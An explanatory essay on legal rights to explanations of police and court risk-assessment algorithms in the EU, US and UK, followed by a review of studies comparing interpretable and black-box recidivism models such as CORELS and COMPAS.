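Most of the duties in the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, apply to "high-risk" systems. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists five kinds of high-risk law enforcement tools: those that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim, act as lie detectors, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk of offending or reoffending, or profile people during an investigation. It also lists facial recognition in crowds and systems that help judges interpret facts and law.

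The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* lists as high-risk a score for young suspects in police detention, which resembles HART, and reoffending scores for probation officers, prisons and criminal courts. COMPAS would therefore probably be high-risk at any of the stages where American agencies use it. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen are not high-risk if they don't point to individuals. Nor are crime-linking systems, even ones that analyse descriptions of suspects. These examples are provisional because the Commission has not yet finalised its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

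People who live in a street flagged by a place-based forecast may see more police patrols, but the Act gives them no right to an explanation of why their street was flagged. Excluding these forecasts is easy to defend in theory because they are not accusations against any individual.

The Act may not cover a very simple tool, for another reason. It applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems whose rules were defined only by people. The PSA is a borderline case, because researchers derived its factors from data but the finished tool is a short table of points. If it is excluded, the Act would not require anyone to explain it, even though tools like it are the easiest to explain.

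For systems that do count, the main duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Who learns what | Special rule for police | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | The deployer gets instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and how to read the output | None | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and override it | Countries may waive the two-person check of face matches | 2 December 2027 |
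| 26 | Deployer | Affected people learn that the deployer is using the system on them | The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | A regulator gets an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | No summary in the EU register | 2 December 2027 |
| 49 | Provider and public deployers | The public can read an entry in an EU register | Entries are secret and shorter | 2 August 2026 |
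| 86 | Deployer | An affected person who asks gets an explanation | EU or national law may restrict the right | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, but it does not require an interpretable model. The instructions must cover any features that help to explain an output "where applicable", which seems to allow systems without such features. The developers of a tool like HART could probably comply by writing a good manual about its error rates and the gaps in its data.

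Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to guard against automation bias. It also forbids a deployer to act on a facial recognition match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. That check might have helped in a case like Angela Lipps's, but a country may exempt its police from it if its law treats the check as disproportionate.

The assessment under Article 27 describes how a force will use the tool, whom it may harm, and what the force will do if harm occurs. The force sends the assessment to the national regulator, which for policing is normally a data protection authority. The public can usually see at least a summary in the EU register, but the European Commission's *Article 49* puts police, migration and border systems in a "secure non-public section" that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

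Because these entries are secret, people cannot use the register to find out what software their local police use. The entries also contain less information than the public ones. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields that do not apply to the police. Providers may leave out the instructions for use and the description of the system's input data and operating logic, and police forces may leave out the summaries of their impact assessments. If a provider decides that a tool on the high-risk list poses too little risk to fall under the main duties, it must still register the tool but need not give its reason.

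Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

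The right applies even when a person makes the final decision, which matters in policing because an officer or judge usually does. What the explanation must contain is less certain. A force might tell a suspect that the tool rated him high risk and that high-risk suspects cannot enter a diversion programme. That explains the tool's role and perhaps the main element of the decision, but not which facts produced the rating. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a stronger reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), saying that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the force should also tell the suspect which facts mattered.

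AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already contains a similar right. This is plausible for someone refused a loan, but a suspect cannot use the GDPR right against the police. Article 86 could therefore matter more in policing than in lending, unless national law removes the right in police cases.

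### The date that applies to police systems

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed many of them through the Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include police and court uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

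Article 86 keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The duty to register systems, in a later section of Chapter III, also keeps the general start date.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that makes them high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lawyer could argue that the existing list is enough. The police could reply that no system on it is legally high-risk yet.

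The transitional rule for existing systems is a bigger obstacle. If a system is in use before the high-risk duties start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a date also shown in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Read literally, the rule delays the whole Act, including the right to an explanation in Article 86, for every police tool now in use. Someone the police score with one of these tools today might therefore not have that right until 2030.

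According to the Omnibus's preamble, if one copy of a system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the delay also covers later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A police force could presumably buy a 2026 risk tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those used at borders, have until the end of 2030.

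### The Law Enforcement Directive

Until those dates arrive, people mostly have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs personal data in policing and criminal justice through national laws that vary in their details. The AI Act refers police to Article 13 of the directive, which requires an authority to make available its identity, its purposes, and the person's rights to complain and to request their data, but does not require it to mention an algorithm.

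A country may also let its police delay, restrict or omit the further details that the directive requires in specific cases, for example to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights. There is good reason for this, because a suspect who learns during an inquiry that software has linked him to a series of burglaries may destroy evidence. That reason is weaker once the inquiry is over, and it is not very strong for a score that officers calculate openly in a custody suite.

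People can ask for the data the police hold about them and for information about where it came from. This would reveal a wrong conviction on someone's record, but not necessarily how the error affected a score, because the directive lacks the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the police refuse access, the person can ask the data protection authority to check the records, but the authority may be able to tell them only that it has done so.

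The directive also prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Its preamble includes an explanation "of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but a preamble only helps courts interpret the articles and does not create a right alone. The prohibition does not cover decisions made by an officer who genuinely considers a score first.

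### Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the court examined a directive under which authorities screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Computers compare booking records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as unusual combinations of route and payment. Officials then review each match. The court cited figures showing that reviewers rejected at least five out of six automated matches in 2018 and 2019.

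The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, reasoning that such criteria are not pre-determined. This does not prohibit all machine learning. HART learned from old records, but the finished version did not change after each new suspect. A model of that kind may be compatible with this part of the judgment if officials review and freeze it before use.

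The court also warned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to know why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective legal remedy and, in particular, of a way to challenge discrimination. This objection also applies to models that no longer learn, because one as large as HART is just as hard to follow as one that keeps learning.

The judgment also offers a sensible answer to the fear that transparency helps criminals, by requiring less disclosure before a case reaches court than after. While a passenger is deciding whether to sue, the authorities must help them understand how the criteria and programs work, but need not reveal the criteria themselves. Once the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine both the criteria and how the programs work. So must the passenger, unless state security is at risk.

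*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, is more specific about what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked why, but the Vienna court that referred the case to the EU Court of Justice noted that the credit company's information suggested she had good credit. The explanation therefore had poor fidelity, meaning that it did not match the result it was supposed to explain.

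The EU court held that, under the GDPR, she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

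The court also limited companies' use of trade secrecy to withhold information. A company that considers the information confidential must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A country cannot give trade secrecy automatic priority. Under a similar rule in Wisconsin, a judge could at least have inspected the COMPAS weights before deciding whether Loomis could see them.

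But the judgment does not directly apply to most police decisions. The GDPR excludes data that police and prosecutors process to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and the Law Enforcement Directive has no matching right to the logic of a decision. The GDPR right also mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement. In an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), also under the GDPR, the court loosened that condition by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another body relies heavily on it.

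*Dun & Bradstreet* binds a benefits office that uses an automated score for ordinary administration, and judges may borrow its reasoning when deciding what "clear and meaningful" requires in Article 86. For a suspect, *Ligue des droits humains* is probably the better authority. It concerns law enforcement directly and relies on the right to an effective remedy, which applies whenever national authorities carry out EU law.

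### Rules in the United States

No general American law gives defendants an explanation of a risk score, but Idaho passed an unusually strong disclosure law for pretrial tools in 2019. The law requires the records used to build and validate such a tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. When a court has considered a score, the defendant may review all the calculations and data used to produce it. Nobody may claim trade secrecy to withhold the tool's records in a court case.

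The law combines disclosure with most of what a defendant needs for an explanation. It applies only before trial, so it would not have covered Rodríguez's parole hearing or Loomis's sentencing. It also does not require the model to be simple, so a court that used a random forest could comply by disclosing hundreds of decision trees.

California's 2019 law on pretrial tools requires pretrial agencies to publish each item on a tool's form, with its scoring and weight, and to validate the tool at least every three years.

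The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. They must also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for sensitive work.

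The memorandum does not require agencies to explain individual decisions. The 2024 memorandum it replaced encouraged explanations and required agencies to notify people when certain uses of AI led to an adverse decision about them. The new memorandum dropped the notice requirement, and an appeal is of limited use to someone who does not know that software was involved. The new memorandum also does not bind state courts or local police, which handle most American criminal cases.

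Some states have begun to regulate police reports drafted with AI. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a report must carry a notice if an officer used AI to write it, and the department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The department must also record who used the tool and which audio or video the draft was based on. Utah requires a notice too. These rules let a defence lawyer compare the draft with the recording, but they do not require an explanation of how the language model chose its words.

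### Rules in Britain

The British government has a standard form for describing its algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body first gives a short account in plain English of what a tool does and why. It then adds details about who is responsible, what data the tool uses, how staff use its output, how people can appeal, and what risks the body has found. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024 under government policy, not statute. Police forces can use it voluntarily, as the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces did for a domestic abuse risk tool.

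A record of this sort describes the tool in general. A suspect in Durham could learn from it that HART existed and that prior offending dominated its inputs, but not what HART had forecast for him or whether his police record was accurate.

For individual decisions, people depend on data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed. Until February 2026, British police could make a significant decision by machine alone only if a law required or authorised it. They are now freer to do so, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records or biometrics. The force must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

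A force can withhold these safeguards to avoid harming an investigation or to protect public security, among other reasons. If it does, an official must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This seems a reasonable compromise, because someone still checks the automated decision when the suspect cannot.

The safeguards apply only where no human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. HART would probably have fallen outside them, since a custody officer made the decision with the forecast as advice. Under the Act, authorities judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling determined the decision. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no minimum rate at which officers must depart from the tool's advice. A force whose officers accept nearly every recommendation could therefore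 still argue that they are meaningfully involved.

The public cannot learn from either the standard or the Act which tools the police use. Ministers have promised a separate register from PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing. In an answer to Parliament published in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said the register would set out the tools, their purposes and the safeguards. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promised a first version "by the autumn", developed with Sheffield Hallam University. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) repeated that timetable in *New AI centre to free up frontline time*.

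No first version of the register seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so its contents are still plans. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that entries will describe the risks of each tool and how forces reduce them. The government "expects" chief constables to complete the register and will act if they do not, but the factsheet mentions no legal duty. Disclosure is likely to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch's *England and Wales* points out that forces could then withhold information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security.

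The register has a large gap to fill. Statewatch reports that the Probable Futures research project found police and other criminal justice agencies in England and Wales using at least 27 AI tools and trialling another 27. One, used by West Yorkshire Police, scores how likely people are to reoffend. The project probably missed others, because dozens of forces buy technology separately.

Forces and researchers also disagree about what some tools do. Avon and Somerset Police say their Qlik Sense system is mainly for visualising demand, trends and harm, while the researchers list it as a tool for predicting risk. If the police write the register entries themselves and nobody checks them, even a complete register could give readers a poor idea of what a tool does. Existing documents have similar weaknesses. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, found that the Metropolitan Police's data protection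 assessment for a trial of software from the American company Palantir had gaps on transparency and surveillance.

Parliament may press for more explanation. On 25 November 2026, its Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into how police forces use new technology and whether it delivers the promised benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Standards for a good explanation

Most of these rules define the quality of an explanation only with words such as "meaningful" and "clear". Two official documents are more detailed. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes what a system should achieve. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, specifies what federal departments must tell people.

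NIST's principles are that a system should:

- provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- give explanations that the intended audience can understand
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it reached the output
- operate only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The third principle is that an explanation should accurately reflect how the system produced its output, which NIST distinguishes from whether the output is correct. NIST also recognises that this principle can conflict with the second, that explanations should be understandable. For example, a sentence about a suspect's prior offending would be easy to understand but might leave out much of what HART did. The last principle would require HART to signal when a suspect came from outside the area covered by its data.

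Canada's directive is more concrete. When a department denies someone a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action against them, it must explain in plain language what part the system played, what data it used and where that data came from, which criteria it applied, and what output it produced. The department must also justify the decision, giving the main factors behind it, and tell the person about any way to appeal.

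If a parole board had to send Rodríguez such a letter, he could see the questionnaire data and the criteria together. He might still not learn the exact weight of question 19, because the directive requires only the main factors, not the calculation. The directive covers administrative decisions by federal institutions and does not bind provincial or municipal police, so it is more useful as a model for police rules than as an example of them.

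NIST asks for explanations that are faithful to the model, but its guidance is voluntary and does not specify their contents. Canada's directive makes specific contents compulsory but sets no test of whether they match the model. A department's letters could therefore contain every item on the Canadian list and still be based on a model that imitates a black box inaccurately. A department that knew about the mismatch could hardly call those explanations meaningful, but the directive sets no numerical standard that would require it to check for one.

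None of the laws and standards described here sets a minimum fidelity for explanations, a reading level, or a share of recipients who must be able to say correctly what would have changed their result. The AI Act requires "sufficient" transparency. European standards bodies might eventually define this more precisely. Delays in their standards were one reason the Act's high-risk duties were postponed.

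Legislators set numerical requirements for other aspects of these tools. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match and requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, and California requires validation every three years. American credit law comes slightly closer to setting a number for explanations. A lender must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and the official commentary has long advised that giving more than four is unlikely to help. This advice limits the length of an explanation but provides no test of whether it is true.

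An agency could write its own tests for explanations into a purchase contract without waiting for a new law. It could require a tool's explanations to match the model in a stated share of cases, and ask a sample of defendants to use the explanation to find a planted error in a form. A single national threshold would be harder to justify, because auditors and suspects need different explanations.

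## Accuracy comparisons between interpretable and black-box models

None of these laws and standards requires an agency to choose an interpretable model. Garrett and Rudin think that judges and lawmakers have not required one partly because they assume that complex models predict better. If that assumption is right, requiring interpretable models would lead to more wrong forecasts, and courts relying on them would jail some people needlessly and release others who go on to hurt someone. If it is wrong, courts and police forces that use black-box models are giving up understanding without gaining accuracy.

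### Why there may be a simple model among the best

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data, meaning tables with one row per case and meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. She reports that, on such data, short lists of rules usually predict about as well as random forests or neural networks. She allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but she had not encountered one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and lending.

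Rudin came to this view while trying to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from old repair tickets and cable records. On a fixed set of data, the methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team improved accuracy much more by noticing what looked wrong in the simple models and correcting the data.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why interpretable models should often be as accurate as black-box ones. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that these two ideas conflict, because if a great many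 different models are nearly the best, some of them are probably simple. She thinks Breiman missed this because he compared complex models only with straight-line formulas and with decision trees that his 1984 program built one question at a time, without going back to check for a better tree.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-best models formally. In slightly simplified notation, the Rashomon set is

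*R*(θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*b*) + θ }.

*F* is the family of models being considered, such as all decision trees with at most four levels of questions. *L*(*f*) is the share of past cases that model *f* gets wrong, *b* is the model in the family with the fewest errors, and θ is a tolerance that the analyst picks. If the best model is wrong in 33 per cent of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the family that is wrong in at most 34 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole family.

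The set is likely to be large when the outcome is noisy, meaning that it often differs between people with identical records. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give the example of reoffending, which may depend on whether someone happens to find a job. Suppose one model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and another in 20 per cent, and noise then reverses the outcome in a random 30 per cent of cases. An error rate of *e* becomes *e* + 0.3(1 − 2*e*), which gives 34 per cent for the better model and 38 per cent for the worse one. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four, so with θ at 0.05 the worse model now belongs to the set.

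Semenova and colleagues also describe how noise can lead analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's results on old cases a poorer guide to its results on new ones. Analysts see this when they test a model on held-back cases, and they respond by restricting themselves to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family are good, and one of the good ones may be simpler still. In the researchers' experiments with decision trees, the depth that did best on held-back cases fell as they added noise.

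A large Rashomon set makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. The simple family must also be able to approximate the complex one fairly closely. A straight line, for example, can't follow a risk that falls steeply in a person's twenties and then levels off, even if many curves can. Even a large Rashomon set is also a tiny share of all possible models. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite estimates of around 10⁻³⁷ per cent for a tolerance of five percentage points. Finding a member by chance is practically impossible, so much of the recent work develops better search methods.

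Before paying for a search for an interpretable model that matches a black box's accuracy, an agency can get a rough idea of its chances by comparing several standard methods on its data. Semenova and colleagues found that when such methods score about the same, the Rashomon set, which is the set of models with close to the best accuracy, tends to be large. A larger set is more likely to include an interpretable model.

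### A three-rule model for rearrest

The rule about young men that Rudin, Wang and Coker used as an example came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how it works. The program starts with a stock of simple conditions, 122 on average for the Florida data, such as "aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences". It looks for the ordered list of conditions that minimises

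share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules.

The researchers set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it reduced the error rate by at least half a percentage point. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best score any completion could reach. If that score is worse than that of a list already found, it discards the unfinished list and all its completions. When no lists remain to check, the search has proved that no other list made from those conditions scores better on the data than the best one found.

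The researchers ran CORELS on ProPublica's records of 6,907 people from Broward County who had COMPAS scores. They split the records into ten parts, built a list from nine of them and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The outcome was a new charge within two years. The most common list was:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
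2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

(The example at the front of the paper, which Rudin's article repeats, has 21 to 23 in the second rule.)

Suppose police arrest Daniel, who is 19 and has no record, and Maria, who is 24 and has two prior offences. The list predicts that police will arrest Daniel again because he meets the first condition, and that they won't arrest Maria again because she meets none of the conditions. Daniel's lawyer can see at once that the prediction was based on his age and sex, and that a 19-year-old woman with no record would have received the opposite prediction.

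Across the ten tests, the CORELS lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, if a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a prediction of rearrest. The results varied by almost two points from one test to another, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Random forests and seven other methods did no better, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

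Both figures are less impressive than they look because ProPublica's file contained too many reoffenders, as Barenstein showed. The true reoffending rate was about 36 per cent, so a rule that predicted no rearrest for anybody would have been right 64 per cent of the time. Applying ProPublica's error rates for Black and white defendants to the corrected rate gives COMPAS an accuracy of about 65 per cent. CORELS used the same file, so its lead over that rule probably shrinks too. The comparison still shows that COMPAS's longer questionnaire added no visible accuracy, though both models are weak predictors.

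The experiment also shows a drawback of having many good models. In three of the ten rounds, CORELS added a rule that predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. When the researchers removed sex from the data, CORELS produced a list that predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three priors and anyone under 25 with two or three priors. They describe this list's accuracy, too, as comparable to that of COMPAS.

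| List | Daniel (19, no priors) | Maria (24, two priors) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common list | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| List with the extra rule | Rearrest | Rearrest |
| List without sex | No rearrest | Rearrest |

The first and last lists disagree about both of them, and average accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either list. Someone still has to choose, and that choice could decide who goes home. Complex models have the same problem, but with lists this short, Daniel's lawyer can at least find out that another, equally good model would have cleared him. Heile and colleagues developed a program that lists nearly all the near-best decision trees for a dataset, so officials could look through them for one that ignores sex, for example, and publish their reasons for choosing it.

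### Amateurs, two inputs and COMPAS

Rudin helped to write the papers on CORELS and the Rashomon set, so results from other groups are especially useful. The best known is from an experiment by Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that they showed online workers short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants, each giving seven facts such as age, sex and criminal history, and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers for each defendant, the crowd was right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

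They also fitted a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, it performed almost identically to COMPAS in both accuracy and bias. This result is more relevant here because it compares two models, and it agrees with the CORELS result, which was obtained by a different method. But the regression also shares the racial disparities in COMPAS's errors.

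The comparison with amateurs attracted more attention and more criticism. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue that the experiment gave the workers an unfair advantage. The descriptions left out irrelevant details, whereas a judge has to find the useful facts in a thick file. The workers also learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy. Individual workers, as opposed to the pooled crowd, did slightly but significantly worse than COMPAS. Several of these critics have spent their careers on risk assessment, though they say they have no ties to the maker of COMPAS.

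Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under conditions like the original ones, people were right 64 per cent of the time, COMPAS 65 per cent and the researchers' own logistic regression 68 per cent. The researchers then asked about violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11 per cent of the defendants. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback, but only 60 per cent without it, when they kept overestimating the danger. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89 per cent of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a tool when the outcome is rare.

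Lin and colleagues compared how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. For one set of records from a south-western state, they supplied ten extra facts about each defendant, on matters such as work and drinking. The half that participants ranked riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74 per cent when ranked using the LSI-R, an established questionnaire, and 80 per cent when ranked using the researchers' regression model.

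These results are good evidence for using a statistical model instead of unaided intuition, but not for using a black box, since the better predictor was a logistic regression with 15 inputs, which adds up weighted facts much as the PSA does. They also suggest that two inputs may be too few when an agency has richer records. People still cite the original result in legal arguments without these qualifications. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* mentions several commentators who use it to argue that risk instruments are no more accurate than laypeople.

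### Twelve prediction tasks in Florida and Kentucky

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of interpretable and complex models for predicting rearrest. It uses data on 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. For each place, it compares the models on 12 tasks, predicting six kinds of new offence (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over both six months and two years.

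They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 per cent. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best interpretable model and the best standard machine-learning method.

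| | Two-year tasks | Six-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Kentucky | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

The paper gives the sizes of these gaps but does not always identify which type of model was more accurate. In Kentucky, it was probably the complex models. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each built to correct earlier mistakes, beat every other standard method there on all 12 tasks. A lead of 0.9 points means ranking nine more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. So interpretable models may be less accurate when records are plentiful, but only by a very small amount.

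The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. The best interpretable models in Broward, and two of the three best in Kentucky, were additive models, which use a separate curve to score each input and then add up the scores. One additive model for Kentucky used 14 inputs and 28 thresholds. A judge could follow it with some patience, but not from memory. Wang and colleagues counted ordinary logistic regression as non-interpretable when it used many inputs, although some people would call it interpretable. In Broward it was among the best of the "complex" methods.

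They also built scorecards that anyone can add up. The one for new offences of any kind in Kentucky gives a point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. It then converts the total *s* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − *s*)).

The scorecard has only four possible results, 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent, so nobody needs to do the sum. These scorecards ranked people less well than the other interpretable models in Kentucky, and on the two-year task for any offence even the PSA beat them by 0.3 points. Replacing a black box with a model shown as a page of curves barely reduced accuracy, while simplifying further to three lines of arithmetic reduced it somewhat more.

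Moving a model to another place reduced accuracy much more than making it interpretable did. For predicting any new offence within two years in Broward, the standard methods scored 3.5 to 6.0 points lower when trained in Kentucky than when trained in Broward. In the other direction, the standard methods lost 5.1 to 8.6 points and the interpretable models lost 4.6 to 12.0. Reoffending peaked in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky but between 18 and 29 in Broward, so a model trained on one pattern misjudged people in the other place. Some of the loss may have come from the data, because Kentucky's counted only charges that led to a conviction, while Broward's counted all charges. Even so, a county probably risks losing more accuracy by buying a model built elsewhere than by insisting on an interpretable model built from its own records.

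### Where complex models have the advantage

The best-known study in favour of a complex model for bail is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained boosted trees on arrests in New York City and simulated what would happen if courts released the people with the lowest predicted risk. They estimated that the city could reduce missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40 per cent fewer people without an increase in missed court dates.

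The headline figures compare the trees with judges, so they don't show how much of these large gains a good scorecard would have captured. The results from Kentucky suggest it would have captured most of them. The size of the gains makes a few tenths of a point of accuracy seem worth having, but defending the complex model on accuracy requires comparing it with the best interpretable model, built from the same records with equal care.

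Rudin's 2025 paper accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise in these problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance doesn't hide the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. The individual inputs also lack meaning on their own. An officer can understand "more than three prior offences" but can't identify a face from the brightness of one pixel.

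In 2018 Rudin suggested that designers could build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. For example, a model can compare a new case with stored examples and show an analyst which ones it relied on. This would help a detective assess a possible face match, though the calculation behind the comparison would probably still be too complex to follow. Her 2025 paper doesn't name an interpretable system that is as accurate as the large networks on images or language. For now, a police force that wants the most accurate facial recognition probably has to use a black-box model. This matters less than it would for a risk score, because officers can check a match against other evidence, though they failed to do so with Angela Lipps.

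Free text may allow a compromise between interpretable and black-box models. Case files contain facts that no table records, and extra facts about work and drinking improved the ranking of Lin and colleagues' model. A language model could extract such facts from a file, and a simple scorecard could then add them up. A defendant could check each extracted fact against the file, even though nobody could say exactly how the language model had found it. It is unclear whether this approach would be as accurate as a black box that reads the whole file.

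A suspect's DNA is either in a sample or not, but when several people's DNA overlaps, the same measurements may fit several explanations. Forensic scientists can make sense of the measurements, which ought to help an interpretable method. Garrett and Rudin's examples show that secret DNA programs can be unreliable, but not that an interpretable one would be as accurate. Disclosure is the more immediate remedy, and some courts now order it. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ruled in *State v. Pickett* that the defence must be allowed to see the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele.

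### Rearrest and where police look

All these comparisons of risk models measure success against official records, and arrest records depend on what the police do as well as what the person does. Suppose 1,000 people return from jail to each of two districts, and 400 in each district commit a new offence. If police arrest half the offenders in the heavily patrolled district and a quarter in the other, the records will show 200 rearrests in the first and 100 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although they reoffend at the same rate. An analyst who then tests the model on later arrests will find it accurate, because police still patrol the first district more heavily.

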